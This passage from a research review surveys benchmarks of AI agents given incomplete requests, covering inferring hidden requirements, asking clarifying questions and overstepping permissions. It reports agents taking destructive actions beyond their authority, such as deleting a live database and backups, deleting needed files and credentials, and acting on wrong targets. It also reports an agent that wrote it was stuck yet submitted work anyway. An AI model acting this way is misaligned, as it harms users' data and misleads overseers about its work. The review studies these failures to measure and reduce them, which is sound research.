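The simulated user is another simplification. GPT-5.6-Terra writes the messages from prepared descriptions of what went wrong. When Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 messages five times each, 96% of the new versions conveyed the right information and included nothing the user had not observed. The simulation is therefore consistent, but real users also explain themselves badly, reveal their needs bit by bit, and sometimes complain about the wrong thing.

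The choice of models also limits the findings. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and several Chinese models, but no Claude or Gemini models. The only Google model was Gemma, one of the four small models tested. Claude Opus 5 helped build the tasks but did not attempt them. The losses of 53 to 67 points therefore apply to only eight models, and other capable models could do better or worse.

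### Everyday requests on a simulated phone

*Implicit Intelligence* tests inference outside programming, where the unstated requirement often depends on what most people would expect. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter divide their 205 scenarios into four categories. In 70 scenarios, the agent must infer the rest of a request from its context. Another 56 involve a risk of irreversible harm, such as deleted files; 46 concern privacy and security; and 33 concern accessibility, where the agent must adapt to a person's needs.

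Each scenario is a text file that lists a few phone apps and settings, the actions available for each, and the effects of those actions. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by reading this file and returning the result of each action the agent takes. In repeated trials with identical actions, its simulation was 98.6% consistent. The agent sees the request and descriptions of the apps and settings, but not the rules that govern them, and it cannot ask the user anything. Another model, GPT-5.2, then checks the agent's actions and the phone's final state against the scenario's criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

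In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to turn on mono audio, because in stereo each person would hear only one channel. It also has to correct the sound balance, which is set so far to the right that one listener would have very little volume. Changing to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent must start it again.

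An agent can find all this by reading the settings, but the scenario gives no reason for the uneven balance. A user with weaker hearing in one ear might have chosen it. The criteria require the agent to centre the balance, but not to restore the old value or mention the change. Although the scenario passed expert review, people could still disagree about what the user needs.

The best model in the original paper, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's later leaderboard with 53.2%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% at the same high reasoning setting. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the newer model may not be worse, but the scores show no sign of steady improvement between versions.

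Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts in which the agent could have discovered the missing information. Many agents acted on the initial state without looking further. Others turned on the main feature but missed the settings it depends on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. In a scenario about deleting old interview recordings, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 selected files by date and deleted four, two of which belonged to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Gemini 3 Flash, which ranks well below both models overall, checked Reminders and deleted only the two recordings that nobody needed.

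The pass rates do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter designed the scenarios to be difficult for frontier models. A planning agent wrote a scenario, and a frontier model attempted it. If the model succeeded, the planner made the scenario harder, for example by adding a timing constraint or a verification step. This continued until the model failed or the process reached its limit. After the expert review, they kept a scenario only if at least one frontier model scored 70% or less on its criteria and at least one scored 100%.

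Selecting scenarios that models fail can greatly raise the reported failure rate. Suppose a model mishandles 50 of 1,000 everyday requests, and 100 of the 1,000 are mishandled by at least one of several frontier models, including this one. A benchmark that keeps only those 100 requests will report a failure rate of 50% for a model that normally fails 5% of the time. Revising scenarios until a model fails raises the rate further. The scores can still help to compare models, but with some caution, because the scenarios were revised against particular models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and were not adjusted to the weaknesses of other models.

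### Separating missed requirements from faulty plans and code

In TiGanEval and *Implicit Intelligence*, the grader checks the agent's result. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) also examines how the agent reached it. It keeps the original wording of 163 real requests for bug fixes and new features from 31 Python and Java projects. Each request comes with reference answers about what it left implicit, a reference plan, and the developers' own solution with its tests.

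To decide what kinds of information to count, the researchers interviewed ten experienced software engineers and derived six categories, ranging from the purpose of a function to the project's naming conventions. Agents running on GPT-5.4 then compared each request with the code and the developers' eventual change, and listed the important points that the request left open. Two authors reviewed every answer. The average task has 4.53 such points. In one request, a user of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine reports that it wrongly strips spaces when importing tab-separated files. The implicit point is that the fix must not affect comma-separated files.

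Zhou and colleagues tested six models in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), with two runs per task. On average, the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks, and the best combination of model and harness, Kimi-K3 in OpenCode, resolved 49.7%. For every failed run, GPT-5.6-Sol compared the transcript with the reference answers and identified the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. Depending on the combination, misunderstood requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, faulty plans for 5.5% to 17.8%, and faulty code for 7.4% to 37.4%.

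This breakdown can reveal differences that a pass rate does not show. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code. In Claude Code, it failed on requirements in 40.5% of runs and on code in 7.4%, while in Codex it failed on requirements in 26.4% and on code in 23.9%. Better inference of requirements would presumably help more in Claude Code, and better programming more in Codex.

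Zhou and colleagues conclude that recovering implicit requirements is the main bottleneck. Labelling each failed run by its earliest error favours this conclusion, because a run with both a misunderstood requirement and bad code counts only as a requirement failure. That run might still have failed if the instruction had stated the requirement. Testing this would require a full instruction for each task, which SWE-RPG lacks. The model's labels are otherwise fairly reliable, matching the consensus of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases.

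Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of each reference plan appeared in the agent's transcript. OpenCode's transcripts covered only 43.8% of the correct locations for changes and 31.1% of the implementation approach, compared with 79.7% and 64.5% for Claude Code's. Yet OpenCode resolved slightly more tasks on average, 33.0% against 32.8%. An agent can apparently understand what to do without writing it down, so a low coverage score may reflect a terse transcript instead of poor inference.

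### When the specification or the question is at fault

An agent can also be given a document that looks like a complete specification but contains mistakes. In *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026), the agent reviews a design proposal for a large open-source project such as Linux, Python or Kubernetes. It receives the original proposal, the code and earlier proposals, all as they stood on the date of submission. It has to list the proposal's faults and suggest revisions, but it does not write the feature. The grader compares this list with what the project's experts raised in the discussion that followed.

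One of the 58 proposals concerns Kubernetes, which assigns programs to the machines in a cluster. Some programs consist of several processes that can only work together. If two such programs each need four graphics processors and the cluster has four in total, each may take two and wait forever for the rest. The proposal was meant to prevent this deadlock, but it still assigned processes one at a time and held their processors in reserve, so the deadlock could occur even if an agent implemented the proposal perfectly. The proposal also did not specify whether one group of processes could start when another group in the same program could not.

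The benchmark has 1,726 weighted criteria. An agent gains credit when it matches a criterion and loses credit when it contradicts one. Points the experts did not raise do not affect the score, since they may be valid. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the criteria were not met by any agent.

A score of 1 represents everything that a group of reviewers established, on average 15 people writing 94 comments. *SLR-Eval* does not report what one expert working alone would score, so the best agent's score does not show that it is less than half as good as a human expert.

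Omissions made up 58.0% of the faults in the proposals, but agents found only 22.8% of them on average, the lowest rate for any type of fault. Agents were better at spotting ambiguous or inconsistent statements, which they could check in the text itself. They did worst on questions of scope and rationale, meeting only 11.1% of those criteria. Past discussions often record such reasons, but agents used only 6% to 16% of their tool calls to read them, compared with 36% to 65% to read code. *SLR-Eval* suggests that agents might improve by spending more time on the project's history, although it does not test this.

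Agents found faults more easily than they repaired them. Even when they correctly identified a fault, their proposals satisfied only 47% of the related revision criteria, and those from Opus 5.5 satisfied 60%.

*XYBench* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) tests models on questions in which the user has misidentified the problem. In one example, a user whose frosting slips off the cupcakes asks how to thicken it, but the cause is that the cupcakes have not cooled. The benchmark contains 8,115 such questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 6,272 of them from WikiHow guides, and most of the others come from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each model answers once, without tools, so the benchmark does not test agents.

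On the Stack Overflow questions, the five models mentioned a solution to the underlying problem in 59% to 71% of their answers, but made it the focus in only 35% to 41%. The top human answers mentioned one in 67% of cases and focused on it in 55%. The models' answers therefore included a useful solution about as often as the human ones, but tended to make it secondary to advice on the approach the user had asked about. The comparison somewhat favours the human answers, because Ai2 used the highest-rated ones to identify the underlying problem.

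Models also seem to recognise a better answer more often than they write one. According to PyTorchKR's summary of *XYBench* (2026), models given two answers to compare chose the one that focused on the real goal in 71% to 84% of cases. On the Stack Overflow questions, adding an instruction to correct misconceptions raised the rate at which models identified them by 10 to 22 percentage points, but barely changed the focus of their answers. Models may fall short partly because they habitually answer the question as asked.

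*XYEval* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. It adds plausible but wrong advice to the bug reports in SWE-bench, such as pointing to the wrong part of the code. The advice is meant to lead to a repair that fails at least some of the tests. An agent can still find the right repair by checking the advice against the code, so it has to reject wrong information as well as work out what is missing.

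### What each benchmark counts as inference

These benchmarks all measure whether a model can go beyond what a request states, but they rely on different evidence, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Where the evidence is | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiGanEval (Liu and colleagues) | Code, records and experiments | The delivered work meets all five requirements | 28.1% on the first submission |
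| *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter) | The state of the phone and common expectations | The actions and final state meet every criterion | 53.2% |
| SWE-RPG (Zhou and colleagues) | The request, the code and its conventions | The work passes the tests; the transcript shows where failed runs went wrong | 49.7% |
| *SLR-Eval* | Code and earlier design discussions | Written faults and revisions match those of the experts | 0.447 out of 1 |
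| *XYBench* (Ai2) | The question itself and general knowledge | The answer focuses on the underlying goal | 41% on Stack Overflow questions |

Benchmarks that grade finished work set the stricter standard. An agent that notices the risk of a double charge but writes a faulty safeguard fails the task, and from the user's point of view it should. But the agent inferred the requirement and failed only in implementing it, which is why TiGanEval's full condition matters. *SLR-Eval* can separate the two abilities because it gives credit for noticing a fault even if the agent cannot repair it. The drawback is that it grades what agents write about a system instead of a working system.

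The benchmarks also differ in how well they ensure that the agent could have found the answer. Liu and colleagues gave the agent a way to discover every requirement and had people check it. In SWE-RPG, the reference answers may be based partly on the developers' later change, which the agent never sees. The criteria in *SLR-Eval* come from discussions held after the date of the agent's copy of the project. Some of the decisions in those discussions follow from the code or from earlier proposals, but others may reflect preferences that the maintainers had never written down. An agent cannot infer these preferences from the environment, and in a real project it would have to ask.

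## Asking the user for what is missing

When a requirement is not in the environment and cannot be inferred from common expectations, the agent has to guess or ask the user. Asking requires the agent to notice that something is missing, judge whether it matters, choose a question the user can answer, and use the answer. A pass rate does not show which step failed, so researchers also score the steps separately.

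| Step | How researchers score it |
|---|---|
| Noticing a gap | Whether the agent asks under a partial instruction and stays silent under a full one |
| Judging whether it matters | Whether the agent learns facts that change the work more often than facts that do not |
| Choosing the question | The share of questions that obtain missing information, and the share of gaps they close |
| Using the answer | The pass rate after the answers, compared with the rate under the full instruction |

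### The ask-or-assume rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's assumption is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

p × L > c.

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that "top customers" means those who bring in the most revenue. If it assumes this and is wrong, someone will need three hours to redo the report, while a question would interrupt the user for ten minutes. The expected loss from assuming is 0.2 × 180 = 36 minutes, which is more than ten, so the agent should ask. It should go ahead without asking only if its chance of being wrong is below 10/180, or about 5.6%, so it needs to be more than 94% sure.

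Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general rule from decision theory. The agent assigns a probability b(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want. U(θ, a) is the value of action a if the user wants θ, so the best the agent can expect from acting now is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

For each possible answer y to a question q, the agent works out its revised probabilities b_y and the value of the best action under them. The question is worth

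VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost c, and stops when no question is worth its cost. If the answer always reveals the truth and so prevents the loss, VoI(q) equals p × L, which gives the simple rule of asking when p × L exceeds c. A question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same action, however uncertain the agent is about the answer.

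Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best of the simpler strategies in 18 of 20 conditions, without the manual tuning that some of them needed. One of those strategies was to keep asking questions until the model's stated confidence passed a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes. The rule leads to more questions when a mistake would be more serious.

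The simple rule assumes that the user knows the answer. If the agent in the payment example asks whether the timed-out payments failed, the user will say yes and be wrong. If users can answer only one such question in four, the expected time saved in the "top customers" example falls from 36 minutes to nine, and a ten-minute question is no longer worthwhile. The agent also needs a realistic estimate of p, which it lacks if it hasn't noticed the gap. The rule treats every interruption as equally disruptive, although a fifth question probably annoys people more than the first. It also measures the loss in hours of rework, which makes little sense if the agent deletes something that nobody can restore.

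### Noticing that something is missing

In *Tell Me More!*, an early test of whether models notice what a request leaves out, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) collected everyday requests such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city" and graded each missing detail on three levels of importance. They put the city at the highest level, because no search can succeed without it, and the meaning of "best" at the middle level. They then trained a small model to ask about such details before an agent starts work. The model correctly judged whether a request was vague in over 85% of cases, but 95 of the 108 test requests were vague, so calling every request vague would have scored 88%.

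*Ambig-SWE* (ICLR 2026) avoids this problem by giving agents either the full issue or the vague summary at random. Vijayvargiya and colleagues recorded whether the agent asked anything in its first three turns. In the neutral prompt, the agent was told to ask if anything was unclear. In the strongest, it was told that its success depended on having all the details. An agent that guessed whether to ask would be right about 50% of the time.

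| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, strongest prompt | Vague issues missed, strongest prompt | Needless questioning, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 76% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Llama and Qwen have almost the same accuracy, Llama because it asked about nearly everything and Qwen because it never asked. Encouraging the models to ask changed how often most of them did, but only the Claude Sonnet models became reasonably good at telling the two kinds of issue apart. The summaries were vaguer than most real bug reports, so the test should have been fairly easy. All of these models are now old.

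A separate experiment measured how much the simulated user's answers helped the agent by comparing three conditions. The agent received only the summary in the hidden condition and the whole issue in the full condition. In the interactive condition, it received a prompt stating that details were missing and requiring it to ask the simulated user for them.

Interaction improved results by up to 74% over the hidden condition. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 20% of issues resolved to about 35%. It cannot mean 74 percentage points, because the highest interactive pass rate reported for any group of issues is 67%. The agents were required to ask questions, so the figure shows how well they can use answers, not how much they would gain if they could decide whether to ask. Without the requirement, they asked nothing on most issues.

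### Judging whether a gap matters

Many missing details do not affect the work. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while an "operator", played by a person or a language model, knows facts missing from the records. Because the tasks are mathematical, a solver can calculate whether each fact matters. It considers the case where the fact holds and the case where it does not, and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result. If one plan is optimal in both cases, the agent has no reason to ask.

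A missing fact can affect the result without affecting the best decision. In a task about blending sweets, using the current price of glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. The current price of maltose does change the best recipe, so the agent should ask the user for that price.

Most facts that change the best plan have a look-alike, a similar fact that does not change it. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and vehicle 2 by 10:40, which does not. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds equally often. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes, so they were only slightly selective. On the 17 larger tasks with exact solutions, this preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions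 per task on those but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

When facts were missing, between 58% and 98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had every fact from the start. The agents also had a solver, so they could in principle have tested whether a possible fact would change their plan before using a question on it.

*CONTRA* (2026) applies the same idea to programming by selecting questions whose answers would change what the code does. With a limit of five questions, it was better than the three other methods at finding the necessary questions while avoiding needless ones, for all four models tested.

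### Penalising both silence and needless questions

Some gaps appear only once the work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice these gaps, using altered versions of 300 established tasks. Half are programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and half come from BIRD, where the agent answers a question by writing a database query. The team works at Scale AI, which produces training data and evaluations for AI models.

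Annotators inserted three to five gaps into each task, of which 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one question mentions "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and another is about schools in northern California but names southern ones. The information that resolves each gap is only in a list that the agent cannot see. The team kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model came close to 90% when given all of this information.

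The agent can send questions to a tool that stands in for a person. A language model compares each question with the hidden list and returns the matching answer, or the words "irrelevant question" if nothing matches. The score for asking, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

- precision = relevant questions / all questions
- recall = gaps resolved / all gaps
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

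An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An agent that never asks resolves nothing, so it also scores poorly.

| Model | Database tasks: full information | Database tasks: agent may ask | Programming: full information | Programming: agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
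| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These rates count a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. In a shorter account of the study, *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a fall from up to 89% to as low as 4%, but no single model fell that far. The 4% matches GPT-5.3-Codex's average over the two kinds of task, and that model averaged about 77% with full information.

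The fall is also steep because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others, will resolve all four gaps in a task only 13% of the time. The results are less extreme when measured by recall, the share of gaps resolved. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks and 35% in programming tasks.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without identifying the missing information. Gemini asked more often on database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad to get an answer. Claude often identified that information was missing but did not act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

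### How much the answers recover

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn a client's answers into working software. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 in total, with artificial data and accounts in place of the clients' own. The agent receives an incomplete request, inspects the files and questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, after which the client becomes unavailable.

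At that point, the researchers start two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wants. The runs are separate so that the agent cannot use the questions as hints for its code.

Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks (67%) and GLM-5.3 Flash the fewest (39%). Li and colleagues also measured the pass rates of two models with no client and with the complete requirements, so readers can calculate what share of the loss each recovered.

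| Model | No client | Client answers questions | Complete requirements | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

Much of the remaining loss seems to come from questions the agents never asked. They could ask as many as they wanted, but when they stopped, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Misunderstanding was less common. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases and incompletely in another 2% to 15%.

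An agent can also understand a requirement and fail to implement it. The code passed the relevant tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that agents had described correctly and 34% to 68% of those they had described wrongly. Even with complete requirements, the two models in the table failed 25% and 29% of the tasks, so better questions alone would not have prevented all the failures.

### When to ask

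Li and colleagues also let the same two models ask questions while coding. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. This is surprising, because an agent that may ask at any time can still ask everything at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with new information. The models may also have started coding too soon because they knew they could ask later, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

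In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of an answer separately from the agent's skill at asking. They took 84 partial instructions from Pu and colleagues' benchmark and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent normally needed with the full instruction. The table gives the results for tasks with online tools, again counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

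| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| The input, such as a data source | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

An agent that learned the goal at the 10% point did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. By 30%, most of that benefit was gone. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway, but their figures give this little support. Providing it at 30% or 50% raised the pass rate by only three points, an eighth of the possible gain, and some of these averages are based on few tasks. Late information was sometimes useful, though. On programming tasks with missing constraints, the pass rate was 68% when the constraint arrived at the 90% point and 56% when it never arrived.

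When each model could decide whether to ask the user questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, long after a missing goal had harmed the work. Every instruction in these sessions lacked something, so the 52% rate is not evidence that GPT-5.2 asked too much, although Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier". A few of its questions may still have been unnecessary, because some of the gaps were harmless.

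An agent can ask early and still inspect the environment first. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also access the database. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained almost as much information with four questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Together with the SWE-Clar results, these findings suggest that agents should inspect the environment, then ask, and only then start building.

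### Training agents to ask better questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model called Clariti to write the questions for a separate coding agent. They first studied which missing information was most closely linked to failure. Error information, such as the exact error message, had the strongest link, followed by details of how to implement the fix. They argue in the text that users most often omit the expected behaviour, which is less important, but in their table users most often omit error information.

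They also compared questions that could be answered from the full issue with questions that could not. A user can respond to "Share the stack trace" by copying the record of the error, but someone reporting a fault is unlikely to know enough about the inside of the program to answer "What is the middleware execution order?"

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and a reward makes the better ones more likely. A judging model gave each set of questions four scores, and the reward was their average:

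- the share of questions that the partial issue did not already answer
- the share that were neither generic nor repetitive
- the share that the full issue could answer
- the average importance of the information they asked for

A set that did badly on an early score received nothing for the later ones. Without this rule, the model could have raised its third score by asking for facts it already had.

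The coding agent resolved 22.4% of 250 issues with no questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, 36.8% with questions from Clariti, and 41.6% when given the full issue. With Clariti, the agent therefore reached 88% of its full-issue resolution rate, but recovered only 75% of the drop caused by the missing information. Clariti's lead over GPT-5 is three issues, too few to be meaningful. More usefully, Clariti asked 3.0 questions per issue, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

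Even after training, only 37% of Clariti's questions could be answered from the full issue. When the researchers removed the score for answerable questions from the training, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%. They attribute the drop to unanswerable questions distracting the agent, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only to 34%. The share was also 34% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano, yet the agent resolved 29.6% of issues with its help.

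Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on HiL-Bench tasks. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a final bonus for the share of gaps it found. If p is the probability that a question is about a gap, then without the bonus, asking raises the expected reward when 0.3p > 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above 25%. Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, and that training on one kind of task also helped with the other. The test sets had only 30 tasks each. The fixed reward also gives every gap equal weight, which suits HiL-Bench because every gap there prevents success. Where some gaps hardly matter, it would teach an agent to ask about them too often.

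### Simulated users who hold the answers

Almost all of these results depend on a simulated user who has the complete requirements, replies at once and never gets tired of questions. In SWE-Clar, a second model also checks the simulated user's replies before the agent sees them, which doesn't happen with a real user. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and 46% of those changed from wrong to right.

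*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulation scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

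The error can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Replacing the model that played the user changed success rates by up to nine percentage points, which is as large as many of the reported differences between agents on benchmarks.

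Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 Ask2Decide sessions. After a wrong plan, people often said only that it was wrong. In 43% of replies, they left out the fact that would have corrected the plan, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Yet the agent's first plan was impossible to carry out less often with people (33%) than with the simulated operator (48%), and after revisions the rates were similar (8% and 6%). The participants had the facts in written notes, so even this study does not show what happens when a user has forgotten the answer or never knew it.

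Researchers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated user to match the human sessions, and it then withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from recorded sessions with coding agents. It generates new replies based on what the original user wanted, so the simulated user can respond to work the original user never saw.

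Even with more realistic replies, these benchmarks don't measure the time an agent spends waiting for an answer. Ask-F1 counts needless questions, but it gives a question the same score whether the answer arrives in a second or the next morning. If the user has left for the day, a question that takes ten minutes to answer can delay the work by 15 hours. The agent then has to decide whether to wait, work on something else or continue on an assumption that it can reverse later, and none of these benchmarks scores that decision.

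## Doing more than the instruction allows

An agent that neither finds the missing information nor asks for it has to assume something. Some assumptions lead it beyond the task, so that it acts on the wrong file or server, changes more than it needed to, or shows private data to the wrong person. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The instruction did not confine the agent to that copy, and the agent deleted the company's live database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the system.

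### Requirements and permissions

A requirement is something the result must satisfy, while a permission covers what the agent may do to get there. An agent can correctly infer what the user needs without having the authority to provide it. In the payment example, the logs show that the shop must avoid charging an order twice, but not whether the agent may alter the shop's order database to prevent that, or test the module on real customers' cards.

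*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) formally defines an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a fixed list of sensitive places, such as the command history. An agent may therefore read ordinary project files, as it must to infer requirements, but may not open private login keys while doing so. A grader that examines only the finished work would miss unauthorised reads, because they leave the files unchanged.

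The definition does not settle which actions a prompt implicitly authorises. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of the credentials for the live system. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. It still passed the check on the requested work because the rubbish was gone. A cautious agent would have deleted the two rubbish files and asked about the others.

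*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 such scenarios in which Claude Code took no overeager actions when the prompt stated the authorised scope. When the prompt left the scope out, the rate of overeager actions rose to 17.1%. The survey attributes this to the agent reacting to the sentence about scope rather than working out the limits from the task. If so, tests that spell out the scope reveal little about how agents behave when users do not mention it.

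### Vague instructions for risky operations

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to find out which kind of vagueness leads agents to overstep. It contains 69 families of tasks from day-to-day software operations, such as deleting old branches of a project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is a simplified version of a real operation and draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. For example, the tasks that destroy data draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

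Every family has one correct, safe action, which stays the same while the wording of the instruction varies in three ways:

- **Intent** has four levels. The clearest states the action in full, and the others remove context and add hints that the system may be live.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Possible damage** has two levels. The operation concerns either a contained development system or a shared one where a mistake would spread and could not be undone.

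This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family, or 2,208 in total. The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without approval. They had real tools where practical and imitations of heavier services.

The grader compares the state of the system before and after each run. It records a wrong target if the agent acted on an object other than the intended one. It records excess scope if the agent did more than the task needed, for example by using too broad a command on the right object. One run can contain both violations. A run is a safe success only if the agent took the intended action and committed neither violation.

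| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope | Either violation | Either violation, if the agent acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
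| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a violation rate of 55.8% to 67.8% "of runs", but this counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the rate is 27.0% to 46.3%. The two measures rank the agents differently. DeepSeek-v4 committed the most violations overall because it acted in 83% of runs, while the Haiku agents acted in about 48%. In the runs where they acted, all three overstepped at nearly the same rate.

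The clarity of the target mattered most. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% of such runs were, and the agent acted on a wrong target in 75.1% of them. Agents acted a little less often as the target became vaguer, in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%. Together, these figures mean that the share of all runs with a violation rose from about 23% to 54%.

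At the vaguest level, the description fits several objects, so an agent that guesses will often be wrong, and one that asks gets no credit for a safe success. Low safe success at this level is therefore not in itself a fault, but the violations are, because the agent could have avoided them by stopping. Even when the target was unique, about a third of the runs in which the agent acted contained a violation. These runs include every level of intent, so the figure doesn't show how often agents overstep when the whole instruction is clear.

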